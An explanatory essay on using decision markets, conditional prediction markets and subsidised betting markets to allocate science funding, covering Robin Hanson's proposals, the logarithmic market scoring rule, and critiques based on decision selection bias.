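# Decision markets and other market-based ways of allocating science funding

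## How a market price can guide a research grant

A decision market is a betting market set up to inform a choice. Traders bet on what would follow from each option, and the decision-maker looks at the prices. Since 1990, the economist Robin Hanson and others have argued that various kinds of betting markets could help decide which scientific research gets funded, a job now done mostly by panels of experts.

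### Grants and prizes

Governments fund much research through grants, which *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes as upfront payments "without contractible goals". The researcher gets the money before she does the work, and no contract specifies what she has to find.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a budget of around $45 billion in 2022, chooses which grants to fund in two stages, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). A scientist submits a written proposal, and at least three expert reviewers write critiques of it and score it from 1 to 9. A panel normally discusses the proposal if its scores are in the better half, and every member then scores it again. NIH staff weigh the average of those scores against the priorities of the institute that would pay, and the institute's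 leaders make the awards. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a program officer gathers outside reviews and makes a recommendation, and a division director generally gives final approval, according to the NSF's guide for applicants. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two.

All this takes applicants a lot of time. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours writing an application, and they put the success rate for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants at around 10%. NIH now describes its review scores as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". In August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing them and to sort proposals into three broad categories instead. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees the NSF, nonetheless found that a competitive process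 relying on expert review is the best way to award funds.

The reviewers' work is largely forecasting, in that they read a plan and guess what will come of it. Neither agency's procedure includes going back five years later to reward the reviewers who guessed well, and Hanson's proposals start from that omission.

Prizes avoid the forecast. In 1908 the Wolfskehl Prize offered money to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and in 1997 it went to Andrew Wiles. Nobody in 1908 had to judge which mathematician was most likely to succeed. But a prize doesn't pay for a laboratory while the research is under way, and it works best where people can say in advance what would count as success. Carnehl and colleagues think grants are better suited to research where people can't define success in advance.

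Traders in a betting market judge a project before anyone has done the work, as a review panel does. But their bets pay out afterwards, so success has to be defined about as precisely as it is for a prize.

### Contracts, prices and resolution

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might cost 60 cents now and pay $1 if an independent laboratory reproduces a project's main result by the end of 2029. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to collect 70 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where nobody sees enough profit in moving it further, which is why people read 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

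Reading a market price as a probability assumes that traders are neutral about risk, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets*. This is reasonable for small bets, but less so when the event would also make the traders generally richer or poorer. Small exchanges also tend to overprice long shots. In July 2003, traders on Tradesports, an online exchange, were bidding 5 cents on the dollar that the S&P 500 share index would end the year below 600, when option prices in Chicago implied a chance of about 1%. This bias matters to a funder who likes risky research, since many of its candidates will be long shots. Still, the markets' general record was good. In the final week before the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs for research, missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points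 on average, against 2.1 for the final Gallup poll.

A contract can pay in proportion to an outcome instead of paying all or nothing. For example, if it pays one cent for every citation a paper collects, its price in cents gives the average number of citations that traders expect.

Someone must eventually rule on what happened, and this ruling, called the resolution, determines what each contract pays. Even contracts that look precise can turn out to be ambiguous. In 1994 the Iowa markets took bets on how many US Senate seats each party would win, and the day after the election, with some votes still uncounted, Senator Richard Shelby switched from the Democrats to the Republicans. Siemens ran an internal market on whether a software project would meet its deadline, and then the client moved the deadline. "Project A succeeds" is much vaguer than either of these, so a funder has to name a measure,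 a date and a judge before opening a market on it.

### A bet that may be called off

An ordinary prediction market on a research project is a flawed guide for a funder because its price reflects both whether the project will get the money and whether it would do well with it. A conditional market separates the two by cancelling and refunding all trades unless a stated condition is met.

A funder has one grant and two candidate projects, A and B. A trader pays 60 cents for a contract on "project A succeeds, if funded".

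| What happens | What the trader receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the grant and succeeds | $1.00 | 40 cents gained |
| A gets the grant and fails | nothing | 60 cents lost |
| A does not get the grant | her 60 cents back | none |

If p is the chance that A succeeds given that it gets the grant, and q is the chance that it gets the grant, a trader who buys a contract at 60 cents has an expected gain in dollars of q × (0.40p − 0.60(1 − p)), which simplifies to q × (p − 0.60). She should buy if p is above 0.60 and sell if it is below, whatever the value of q, so the price tracks p. But q does affect how much she can expect to earn. If A has only a 2% chance of getting the grant, a trader who spots a ten-cent error in the price can expect to earn a fifth of a cent per contract, which is little reward for reading the proposal closely.

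In April 1996 Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, described called-off bets of this sort, using the example of war under different US presidents. He also described a version without refunds, in which traders exchange claims that pay only if a particular combination of events occurs. The Iowa markets used a version of that in 2004. On 29 January, a contract that paid one cent for each percentage point of the Democratic vote share, but only if John Edwards became the nominee, cost 8.2 cents. The matching contract on the Republican share cost 6.6 cents. Together the two contracts paid exactly $1 if the party chose Edwards and nothing if it did not, so their combined price of 14.8 cents implied a 14.8% chance that he would be the nominee. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gives 55.4%, the vote share traders expected him to win as nominee. The same calculation for John Kerry, the front-runner, gives 50.1%.

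Wolfers and Zitzewitz were not sure those figures meant that a Democrat who mainly wanted to win should have backed Edwards. Traders might have thought Edwards would get the nomination only if Southern Democrats became unusually energised, in which case any nominee might have done well. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson calls this kind of gap between what traders expect given a choice and what the choice would cause "decision selection bias".

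### Why a funder needs two prices

Even without that problem, a funder who relies on one price per project can fund the wrong project. Suppose projects X and Y are again competing for one grant, and conditional markets on both give accurate probabilities.

| | Succeeds if funded | Succeeds if not funded | Effect of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Project Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

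X might belong to a famous laboratory that will find the money elsewhere, and Y to a newcomer who won't. A funder who picks the project with the highest price given funding chooses X, even though X would probably have succeeded without the grant. The effect of funding, meaning the difference between a project's outcome with the grant and without it, is four times as large for Y.

Adding up both projects makes the cost of the mistake plain. If the grant goes to X, the expected number of successes is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If it goes to Y, the number is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The funder who followed the highest price has given up 0.3 of a success, while being able to boast of a better record among its own grantees. (If a success for X were worth more than four times a success for Y, X would be the right choice after all. Probabilities alone can't settle how much each result is worth.)

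So the funder needs a second market for each project, on "succeeds, if not funded", in which trades are cancelled if the project is funded. The difference between the two prices can then guide the funder's choice, as Hanson proposed in 1996. The second market's contracts can pay out only if somebody checks what became of the rejected projects, which funders do not usually have to do. If a project plainly could not go ahead without the grant, the second price would be near zero and the funder could skip that market. This applies to an expensive experiment with only one possible backer, but a salaried professor might write their next paper without the grant.

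### Decision markets and futarchy

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices advise or determine the choice. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, credit the idea to Hanson's 1999 article "Decision Markets", but Hanson dates it to his web posting of 25 April 1996. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) calls it a simple combination of two older ideas: that speculative markets are good at pooling information, and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision. His earlier writing on "idea futures", or betting markets for disputed questions, contained only the first.

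Futarchy applies the same device to government. Hanson posted a working paper on it in 2000 and published a journal version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), which works through thirty-three design issues. Voters, through their representatives, choose how to measure national welfare, and decision markets determine which policies are adopted. Under the basic rule, as Hanson states it in *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare. A research funder could copy this division of labour on a small scale. Its board would choose a measurable outcome to increase, such as cures or replicated findings, and traders would predict which proposals would deliver it.

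A funder can treat market prices as advice or commit to following them. If the prices are advice, a panel reads them alongside the proposals and remains free to ignore them. The Iowa prices in 1996 were at most advice to the Republican Party. Berg and Rietz show that the prices indicated Bob Dole was a weak candidate against Bill Clinton, and the party nominated him anyway. To commit itself, the funder announces a decision rule beforehand, such as "fund the project with the largest effect of funding", and follows it whatever the panel thinks.

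In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson prefers binding rules with a clear decision time. If traders don't know when the decision will be made, they have to guess what news might come out first, and their guesses affect the prices. A binding rule also has to specify how large a difference counts. If the estimated effect of funding is 0.12 for one project and 0.10 for another, the gap may be only noise from that day's trading. For accepting or rejecting a single proposal, Hanson suggests fitting a statistical model to the prices around the decision time and approving the proposal only if the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. But binding rules give anyone who wants the grant a reason to try to move the prices in their favor.

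### Three routes from market to money

Using decision markets to choose grants is one way to connect a market with a research budget. The funder still pays before the work is done, as with an ordinary grant, but traders in the market do the forecasting. *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records Hanson suggesting this to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. An aid organisation considering a water purification project could open markets on how much the project would reduce deaths in the region, do the same for rival projects, and fund those with the greatest predicted impact.

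In Hanson's original proposal for science, by contrast, the funder awards no grants. It picks a question, such as whether a certain protein causes a disease, and subsidises a betting market on the answer, typically by covering the losses of a program that is always ready to trade. A laboratory that runs the decisive experiment can buy or sell before the price reflects the result, and its trading profit is its pay. In *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson's abstract for "Could Gambling Save Science?", a paper he first presented in 1990, says this lets funders choose questions "without choosing people or methods". As with a prize, however, the laboratory is paid only afterwards, so it must first find money for both the experiment and its bets.

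Selling shares in a later reward is one way around that delay. A funder promises to pay for good results after they are achieved, and investors give researchers money now in return for a share of whatever the funder pays. Some versions turn the share into an impact certificate, a tradable claim on the credit for a project's good results and on any reward that follows. The investors then have to forecast which projects will succeed, and they bear the loss if a project fails.

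## Hanson's proposal to pay for research through subsidised betting markets

Hanson's first scheme for science was a response to how academics are rewarded. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that publications, grants and tenure all depend on what other insiders currently think, which rewards being popular and eloquent much more than being right. A researcher denied tenure because of an unfashionable idea gains little from being proved right twenty years later. Hanson compared this to a consumer market in which companies that already made similar products reviewed each new one anonymously, at no risk to themselves, and the products they liked succeeded however useless they proved.

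Hanson's main historical example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists took it seriously. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's peers found the theory plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would then have had to either accept those odds as the market's estimate or bet money to lower it.

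The idea of settling such disputes with a wager is much older. Around 1651, chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out proposed dividing several hundred sick people into two groups by lot. Each side would treat one group and count the funerals, with 300 florins at stake.

Under idea futures, most disputed scientific questions would have a market. Journalists would report the prices as the current state of expert opinion, and academics who made strong claims would be expected to back them with at least a token bet.

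### The neutrino story

Hanson used a made-up story to explain how a laboratory could pay for its research by trading. In it, the Great Science Foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, so it spends millions subsidising betting markets on the answer. Traders soon put the chance of a mass above 0.1 electronvolts at about 5%. Gung Ho Labs works out that two researchers could settle the question in three years for about $300,000, and goes ahead.

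By the time the laboratory has its result, the market price is 4%. The experiment implies that the chance of a high mass is at most 0.1%. Without telling anyone, the laboratory bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%. Then it publishes and spends a few months persuading people that the experiment was sound. When the price reaches 0.7%, the laboratory starts selling its bets. It makes a trading profit of $400,000, which is $100,000 more than the research cost.

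Hanson does not say how much money the laboratory had to put at risk, but his prices imply that it was over $15 million. A contract paying $1 if the mass is low would have cost between 96 and 97.5 cents while the laboratory was buying, and would have sold for about 99.3 cents when it began to sell, a gain of roughly 2.5 cents per contract. To make $400,000, the laboratory would have needed about 16 million contracts. An experiment costing $300,000 therefore needs a backer with about fifty times as much to spend on bets.

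The laboratory also makes its money when other traders believe its result, which may be long before anyone knows the true mass. This is uncomfortably close to the old practice of rewarding a good story, except that the traders who believe it are risking their own money. Anyone who buys the laboratory's contracts at 99.3 cents will lose nearly all of that money if the experiment was wrong, so buyers have a financial reason to check the result, which a journal's referees do not.

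A second story, from Hanson, in *Idea Futures*, an article of the early 1990s, follows a graduate student whose professor dismisses his idea about detecting neutrinos. He opens a market on it with $200 of seed money. Years later a senator takes an interest in the odds, and the university quietly bets against him to bring them down. But the university's money makes the market worth the attention of professional speculators, who hire graduate students to redo the calculations. The first experiment follows, and the student eventually makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000. (A different professor gets the credit for the discovery.)

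### How the market maker pays for information

In both stories, the researchers need someone to bet against, but few people have firm views about neutrinos. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe why such markets tend to fail. Traders stay away because other traders are scarce, and anyone who does post an offer reveals what she knows with little chance of profiting from it. In theory, people who trade only to make money should also refuse to bet with each other, because an offer to bet suggests that the other side may know something they don't. A market maker that expects to lose money avoids both problems, because even a lone trader can profit by correcting its price.

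Hanson devised a formula for such a market maker in the early 2000s and set it out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). It builds on scoring rules, which pay a single forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. Hanson's addition was to let anyone replace the current forecast, so long as they pay what the rule owes to the person who made it. A trader who changes an outcome's probability from "old" to "new" ends up with

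b × ln(new ÷ old)

if that outcome happens. Here ln is the natural logarithm and b, the liquidity parameter, is a sum of money that the funder chooses. She gains if she raised the probability of what happened, and loses if she lowered it.

Traders don't have to deal with logarithms themselves. They buy contracts, and the program works out the charge from a cost function, which Chen and Pennock consider the most natural way to implement the rule. For a question with two answers, if traders hold q₁ contracts on one answer and q₂ on the other, the function is

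C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

A buyer pays however much her purchase raises C. Suppose b is $100 and nobody has traded yet. Both answers are then priced at 50%, and C is $69.31. If a trader buys 100 contracts on "yes", C rises to $131.33, so she pays $62.01, and the price of "yes" rises to 73.1%. If the answer is yes, she collects $100, for a profit of $37.99. The first formula gives the same profit, since 100 × ln(0.731 ÷ 0.5) is about 38.

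If a trader believes the chance is p and the price is r, her best move is to push the price all the way to p. Her expected profit is then

b × [p × ln(p ÷ r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − r))].

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy between her belief and the price, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. So the market maker pays people for information the price doesn't yet reflect, at a rate set by b. With a larger b, it takes more money to move the price, and people can expect to earn more by correcting it.

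Each trader pays off the previous one, so the funder's total loss depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade. The most the funder can lose is b × ln(1 ÷ r), where r is the opening probability of the answer that proves correct. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, this is 0.693b, or $69.31 in the example. *LMSR Implementation Notes* (2010) adds that the funder usually loses the maximum, so a funder should treat the subsidy as money spent.

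### The price of confirming what people already believe

The formula gives the subsidy Gung Ho Labs would need if all its profit came from the market maker. By moving the price from 4% to 0.1%, it earns an average of b × [0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.04) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.96)], or about 0.036b. Covering the $300,000 cost therefore requires a b of about $8.3 million. An equally expensive experiment on an evenly balanced question needs a far smaller b.

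| Price before the result | What the laboratory believes after it | Expected profit | b needed to cover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | certain, one way or the other | 0.693b | $433,000 |
| 4% | 0.1% | 0.036b | $8.3 million |
| 4% | certain that the mass is high | 3.219b | $93,000 |

On the 50% question, the funder can lose at most $300,000, exactly what the research costs. In the neutrino market, with b at $8.3 million and an opening price of 4%, the funder loses at most about $340,000 if the mass is low, but could lose about $27 million if it is high. The laboratory must spend about $31 million on contracts to push the price down to 0.1%, for a profit of only about $331,000 if it is right.

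The laboratory doesn't know which result it will get before it runs the experiment. Suppose it accepts the market's estimate of a 4% chance of a high mass, and expects the experiment to settle the question completely. Its expected profit is then 0.168b, so a b of about $1.8 million would cover the cost on average. But it would have a 96% chance of earning only about $73,000, losing most of what it spent on the research, and a 4% chance of earning about $5.7 million. A small laboratory could not take many gambles like that, though a large one with hundreds of projects might.

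The subsidy therefore pays well for overturning a consensus but little for confirming one. Hanson intended something like this, writing in 1990 that being right with a minority should earn more than being right with the majority. This is a reasonable way to reward surprise, but that is not always what a funder needs. A funder deciding whether to approve a drug may care a great deal whether the chance of a fatal side effect is 4% or 0.1%. It could set a very large b and accept the larger possible loss, but it would probably do better to pay for the study directly.

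### The exchange of 1995

*Social Epistemology* published a version of *Could gambling save science* in 1995, along with an exchange between Hanson and three commentators, Arthur Diamond, David Levy and Stephen Dukes. Diamond said it was unclear how a donor would distribute money through the market. Hanson replied with an example Levy had supplied, a statistical study of whether spending on sport or on science does more for a country's productivity. He described how Levy might get paid for the study under three systems.

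Under peer review, the funder needs experts to judge Levy's proposal and then has to monitor his work. If the funder instead offered a prize for the first significant statistical evidence on the question, it would still need experts, but they would judge a finished study, which may be easier, and nobody would have to monitor Levy. If no one claimed the prize, the funder would lose only the cost of offering it.

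Under idea futures, the funder subsidises markets on future productivity, conditional on future spending on sport and on science. If Levy's findings differ from what the prices imply, he can expect to profit by trading against the market maker, even if nobody else trades. Experts approve the questions and later declare the results, such as how much the country spent on sport, but they do not have to judge Levy's study. Hanson called the market maker's money an "information prize". It goes to whoever first brings relevant information to the market, and it can be split among many people who each know a little.

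Dukes doubted that markets in such varied and obscure contracts could support a clearing house like that of the Chicago Board of Trade. Hanson thought they should instead be compared with other ways of paying for research. The subsidy creates the market, which need not be large. Diamond objected that donors would still need to know which important problems were solvable, a skill that distinguishes good scientists. Hanson answered that donors could offer money on every important problem they could think of, since they would lose little if nobody won it. The market maker likewise pays out nothing if nobody moves the price, although the funder has to keep the money in reserve.

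Diamond and Dukes worried about how long researchers would wait to be paid. Hanson replied that somebody has to bear this risk under any system. If researchers are on a salary, the funder bears it, and the researchers have the weakest incentive to produce anything useful. He preferred that the risk fall on large laboratories that can raise money from investors, and he suggested that funders could also reward smaller, more frequent milestones. The sums in the neutrino example suggest how large those laboratories would have to be.

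Hanson was confident that information prizes would sometimes induce research. He conceded that he did not know whether they would be worth the cost of wording questions, judging them and keeping track of prices. He and Diamond agreed that the next step was a demonstration market.

### Alexander's utopia and Hanson's objections

Scott Alexander's blog post *Utopian Science* (Slate Star Codex, May 2014) describes a different way to fund research through a betting market. In his imaginary country, anyone can list a theory, such as "eating grapes cures cancer", on a national prediction market. The market puts a share of the stakes towards an experiment, so a loser might lose $10 while the winner gets only $9. At that rate, a $300,000 experiment needs $3 million in losing bets. A theory attracts no bets, and so gets no experiment, if nobody believes it or nobody doubts it.

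Representatives of the two sides choose a scientist with no strong opinion on the question. Before the experiment, she publishes the complete paper, with question marks where the numbers will go. Bettors who dislike the design can then withdraw, and everyone in the field has to state a prediction and make a small bet, so that nobody can dismiss the experiment once the result is known.

Alexander noted that few people would bet on the mass of the Higgs boson. A government agency would therefore add money to markets on basic research, so that a loser might lose $10 while the winner gains $11. "Science hedge funds" would compete for this money and pay laboratories to find the answers.

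Hanson replied within days in *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought it was a mistake to tax people who bet on theories, because so few people do. The government would have to ban untaxed markets on the same questions, and even then not many people would bet. He also thought the vote on who runs the experiment would be expensive and easy to rig, since someone could buy up bets just before the vote. Finally, he argued that most experiments test several theories at once, so the two sides would often disagree about what a result meant.

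His most important objection was to the subsidy. Adding money to the pot rewards everyone who bets, whether or not they have learned anything. With Alexander's figures, a person who bets $10 on each side loses $10 on one and gains $11 on the other, making $1 without knowing anything. This doesn't work with Hanson's market maker, because a pair of opposite contracts always costs exactly $1 and pays $1, so bettors can only earn the subsidy by moving the price towards the truth.

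### Betting on the verdict of later centuries

The funder must still choose the questions, and in the same post Hanson described a trade-off between specific and abstract ones. A bet on the result of one particular experiment is easy to judge, but subsidising it mostly pays the people who run the experiment, so the funder has in effect chosen its researchers. An abstract question such as "is the universe infinite?" leaves the method open and is closer to what the funder wants to know, but no one can say when or how it will be settled.

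Hanson's solution was to bet on what academics will agree about the question in a century or two, and to call off the bets if they still don't agree. He thought academia was unusually well suited to this because academics work so hard to word claims that keep their meaning over long periods and across fields. If no consensus ever forms, that would usually be a sign that research on the question was not worth much.

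A laboratory can't wait a century for its money, so the subsidy would have to reach it through shorter-term questions. Suppose there is a large subsidy on whether the universe is infinite, and a telescope will soon make a measurement that bears on it. Traders who specialise in keeping prices consistent would want to know what the telescope will find, so they would bet on that as well, which would reward researchers who could predict it. The logarithmic rule helps because a bet on A given B leaves the price of B unchanged, as Hanson proves in his 2007 paper. Someone can therefore bet on what a measurement would imply without taking a view on what it will be. The rule also lets a market cover every combination of a set of questions without raising the funder's maximum expected loss, though updating all the prices may require an impractical amount of computing.

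Later, Hanson came to think that academics and their funders care more about prestige than about accurate answers, and he redesigned the scheme to suit them. Overcoming Bias' *Intellectual Prestige Futures* proposes markets on how historians in the distant future will rank today's researchers, or their individual papers and books. The historians would judge how influential each person should have been if others had chosen more fairly whom to listen to. They might assess only a random 1% of researchers, and bets on the rest would be called off. Hanson expected there to be enough money for thorough assessments, because a dollar earning 7% a year above inflation becomes a million dollars in 204 years.

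Several other posts on Overcoming Bias vary the idea. *Complex Impact Futures* has historians compare projects in pairs, and *Shoulda-Listened Futures* has them say how much attention each work should have received. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson hoped the prices would embarrass universities into changing whom they hire and fund. He asked why, if a department thinks it knows better than the market who deserves a job, its members aren't trading.

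These versions lack a main attraction of the 1990 proposal, which was that the funder could pick a question and ignore who worked on it. Their prices are about people and papers, so a funder who uses them is choosing whom to back, much as a review panel does.

The markets also depend on historians being able to rank past research reliably. Hanson suggested testing this now by asking separate teams to rank work from several centuries ago and seeing whether they agree. Foresight Institute's *Reforming Academic Incentives* gives his rough budget as $5 million for six professors to spend six years on the analysis, then $100 million to choose ten people using the markets. It describes the project as "more worth trying than known to work".

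### Slow answers and difficult judgements

Over half of the 1990 paper answers objections. One is that science takes too long to settle bets. Hanson replied that people buy forty-year bonds without expecting to hold them for forty years. A trader can sell whenever the price has moved in her favour. Her stake can be held in shares in the meantime, so she doesn't give up the return she would have earned elsewhere. He estimated that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to resolve would move by about 1.5% a day, similar to a typical share.

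Hanson admitted that this works less well over longer periods. Suppose a contract on the consensus in a hundred years costs 50 cents and a trader is sure that it should cost 55. If she has to hold it to the end, her extra return is 10% in total, or less than 0.1% a year, which is hardly enough to justify reading a paper. A wealthy trader could also hold the price at the wrong level and wait for others to give up. Century-long bets therefore depend heavily on the links to shorter questions, and on traders who maintain those links.

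Judging costs money, and many questions would attract only small bets, so Hanson proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose a market holds $10, the judge charges $5, and the judge's fee is capped at 10% of the pot. The whole $10 goes into a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying $50. If it wins, 10% of the pot is enough to pay the judge, and if it loses, all the contracts become worthless and no judging is needed. The lottery is fair on average, but it would put off anyone who dislikes risk. The judge's fee also gives traders a reason to sell before the judging date, and Hanson expected most markets to empty this way once the answer became obvious.

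In 1995 Diamond raised the harder problem that scientific progress can make an old question meaningless. One of Alexander's readers gave the example of an experiment to measure the speed of the Earth through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. The aether does not exist, so the question has no correct answer. Hanson agreed that his markets would run more smoothly if old hypotheses kept their meaning, but said changes of meaning might cause trouble for every method of funding.

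Calling off the bets protects the traders in such a case, but the people who discovered that the question was a bad one get nothing, even though theirs may be the most important result of all. In his 1990 paper, Hanson proposed making "this question too vague to judge" one of the possible answers, as a partial remedy. A physicist who suspected that there was no aether could then bet on that answer. Hanson also suggested checking how many of a random sample of scientific questions from several centuries ago now have an answer, to show how serious the problem is before anyone spent money on a market.

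### Secrecy, and whether the cure is worse

A laboratory that plans to trade on its result must keep it secret until it has traded. Hanson accepted this, but argued that once it had traded, the laboratory would want to publish as soon as possible, because publication moves the price. Diamond thought the secrecy would last longer, since a shrewd scientist would bet slowly to avoid tipping off other traders. Hanson replied that the market maker could accept a trade of any size on the same terms as a series of small ones, so a scientist who was content with the funder's money could take it all at once.

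The logarithmic rule does work this way, but it changes the lab's incentives in the neutrino story. If Gung Ho Labs stops at 2.5% before publishing, its expected profit from the market maker is about 0.015b, and traders who read the paper collect most of the rest. To get the full 0.036b, it has to push the price to 0.1% itself. It then has less reason to publish, because if it can afford to hold its contracts until the question is resolved, it will be paid whether or not anyone sees its data. The public would learn from the price that someone was very confident, but not why. The lab still has to convince other traders if it wants its money sooner, and a funder could make publication a condition of trading.

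Partial results are more of a worry. Hanson conceded that a researcher who has found something but can't tell which way it points may "sit tight and wait for further revelations". Many scientific findings are like that, and become useful when somebody else combines them with their own. A reader of his 2014 post added that bets on a future consensus would encourage researchers to publish false results as well as hide true ones. Someone replied that academics already have plenty of incentives to do both. That is true, but a cash reward could still make the problem worse.

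The philosopher Michael Thicke has argued that prediction markets for science may be worse than the problems they are meant to solve. Secrecy is probably the best reason to take that possibility seriously, because researchers seeking trading profits can sometimes do better by saying nothing, whereas academics have to publish to gain prestige. Hanson also recognised dangers such as a trader sabotaging an accelerator or harming patients to slant a medical study, and he suggested limiting the size of bets on the few questions where this seemed likely.

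The harm these markets could do depends on how much research they pay for. In 1990, Hanson proposed that funders start with small subsidies alongside the existing system and raise them gradually, while researchers studied whether fields that got more of their money through markets progressed faster.

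## Whether conditional prices show what a grant would cause

A funder who uses conditional markets to choose between projects needs to know what each grant would cause, whereas a laboratory that trades on its own experiment only needs to find out what is true. Even perfectly accurate conditional prices may not show a grant's effect, because traders also take into account what the award would reveal about the project.

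### A panel that knows more than the traders

Suppose a project is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a grant, it has a 0.8 chance of success if it is strong and a 0.2 chance if it is weak. Traders can't tell which it is, but the review panel can, and will fund the project only if it is strong. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the project is funded and succeeds, and they get their money back if it isn't funded. Their bets therefore count only when the project is strong, so the price settles at 80 cents. If the funder awarded the grant without knowing whether the project was strong, the chance of success would be 0.5.

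The difference of 0.3 is decision selection bias. The traders are right that 80% of projects funded this way succeed, but using the price for a different decision can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a rival project has a 0.6 chance of success and nobody has private information about it. If a board compares prices of 80 and 60 cents and funds the first project without consulting the panel, it chooses the worse one. If it lets the panel fund the first project when it is strong and the rival otherwise, the chance of success is 0.7. The price of 80 cents is therefore right only if the panel makes the decision, and the panel doesn't need the price because it already knows whether the project is strong.

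The market on "succeeds, if not funded" has the opposite bias. Suppose that without a grant, a strong project has a 0.3 chance of success and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. The grant then adds 0.5 for a strong project and 0.1 for a weak one, an average of 0.3. But the panel turns down only weak projects, so the price without funding is 10 cents, and the two prices differ by 70 cents. A funder who took that difference as the effect of a blind grant would estimate 0.7, more than double the actual average of 0.3.

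### How the objection developed

Hanson says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he discussed this problem in a talk in October 1999, the year he published "Decision Markets". In slides from 2002, he warned that conditional prices could contradict what traders know if the traders think the decision-maker will use information they lack. He thought such cases were uncommon.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) showed that the bias doesn't require anyone to have secret information. It imagines an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters want to know whether the result will affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios. North Korea attacks in two of them and doesn't in the other five, no matter who wins, so the risk is 2/7 under either president. But Clinton wins in three scenarios and Bush in four, and each group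 includes one attack. Conditional prices would therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, and voters who relied on them would choose Bush even though the winner doesn't affect the risk.

The two risks differ because Kim Jong Un might lose power before the election, which would affect both who wins and whether there is an attack. Traders don't know whether this will happen when they bet, but voters know whether it has when they vote. One solution would be to run separate markets for each possibility, but the number of markets doubles with every yes-or-no factor that might matter. Anders_H thought a better solution, at least in theory, was a binding commitment to choose the president by the prices alone.

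In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, rather than causal decision theory, which considers only what the act would bring about. Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with strange cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled some boxes according to what it expects you to choose. But a reader of the blog post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* observed that conditional markets can differ from causal ones in everyday cases too. Traders can learn a lot from someone else's choice, even if the person choosing learns little from it because she already knows her own reasons.

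*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example that resembles a grant panel. Scott Alexander had suggested letting traders predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. Dynomight imagined an assistant who passes on only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Traders who know this can make money over time by buying every contract priced below 80 cents, however bad the appeal, because they get a refund if Alexander never reads it. All the prices therefore rise to at least 80 cents. A funder whose staff discard weak proposals before the panel meets would have the same problem with a market on "the panel approves, if it reads this".

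Specifying that the decision comes before the outcome doesn't solve this either. In Dynomight's example, a company's new billionaire owner may hate the chief executive enough to sack him and then ruin the company out of spite. A sacking would be evidence of that hatred, so traders would expect it to be followed by a lower share price even if the chief executive was terrible. In research, an award may be a sign that a funder is already keen on a topic and plans to support it for years. Traders will then expect the project to do better, but partly because of the later money, which the funder might have spent anyway.

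### Two coins and a theorem

Three years later, Dynomight argued that the bias can persist even if the prices alone determine the decision. Suppose a coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, and both are equally likely, so a trader's best guess is 40%. If someone will measure the coin first and toss it only if its chance of heads is above 50%, a contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 60 cents, because the trader gets a refund if the chance turns out to be 20%. Now suppose nobody measures the coin, and the market's operator tosses it only if the closing price is above 50 cents. If other traders know something about the coin, the price is more likely to close above 50 cents when the chance of heads is 60%, so the trader should still pay more than 40 cents.

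In Dynomight's main example, traders bet on whether each of two coins would land heads. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is therefore the better one to flip. But a trader who expects others to discover the truth about B will pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, the other traders will push its price up and she will win her bet. If it always lands tails, they will push its price down and she will get her money back.

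The chance of discovery can be quite small. Suppose the truth about B comes out before the close with probability r, and that if it doesn't, B still has the higher price and the organiser flips it. A trader who pays x for a contract on B breaks even when

0.59r(1 − x) + (1 − r)(0.59 − x) = 0,

which gives x = 0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41r). This is more than 60 cents if r is above about 4%. If r is 50%, B costs 74 cents, and it would beat even a coin that everyone knew had a 70% chance of landing heads.

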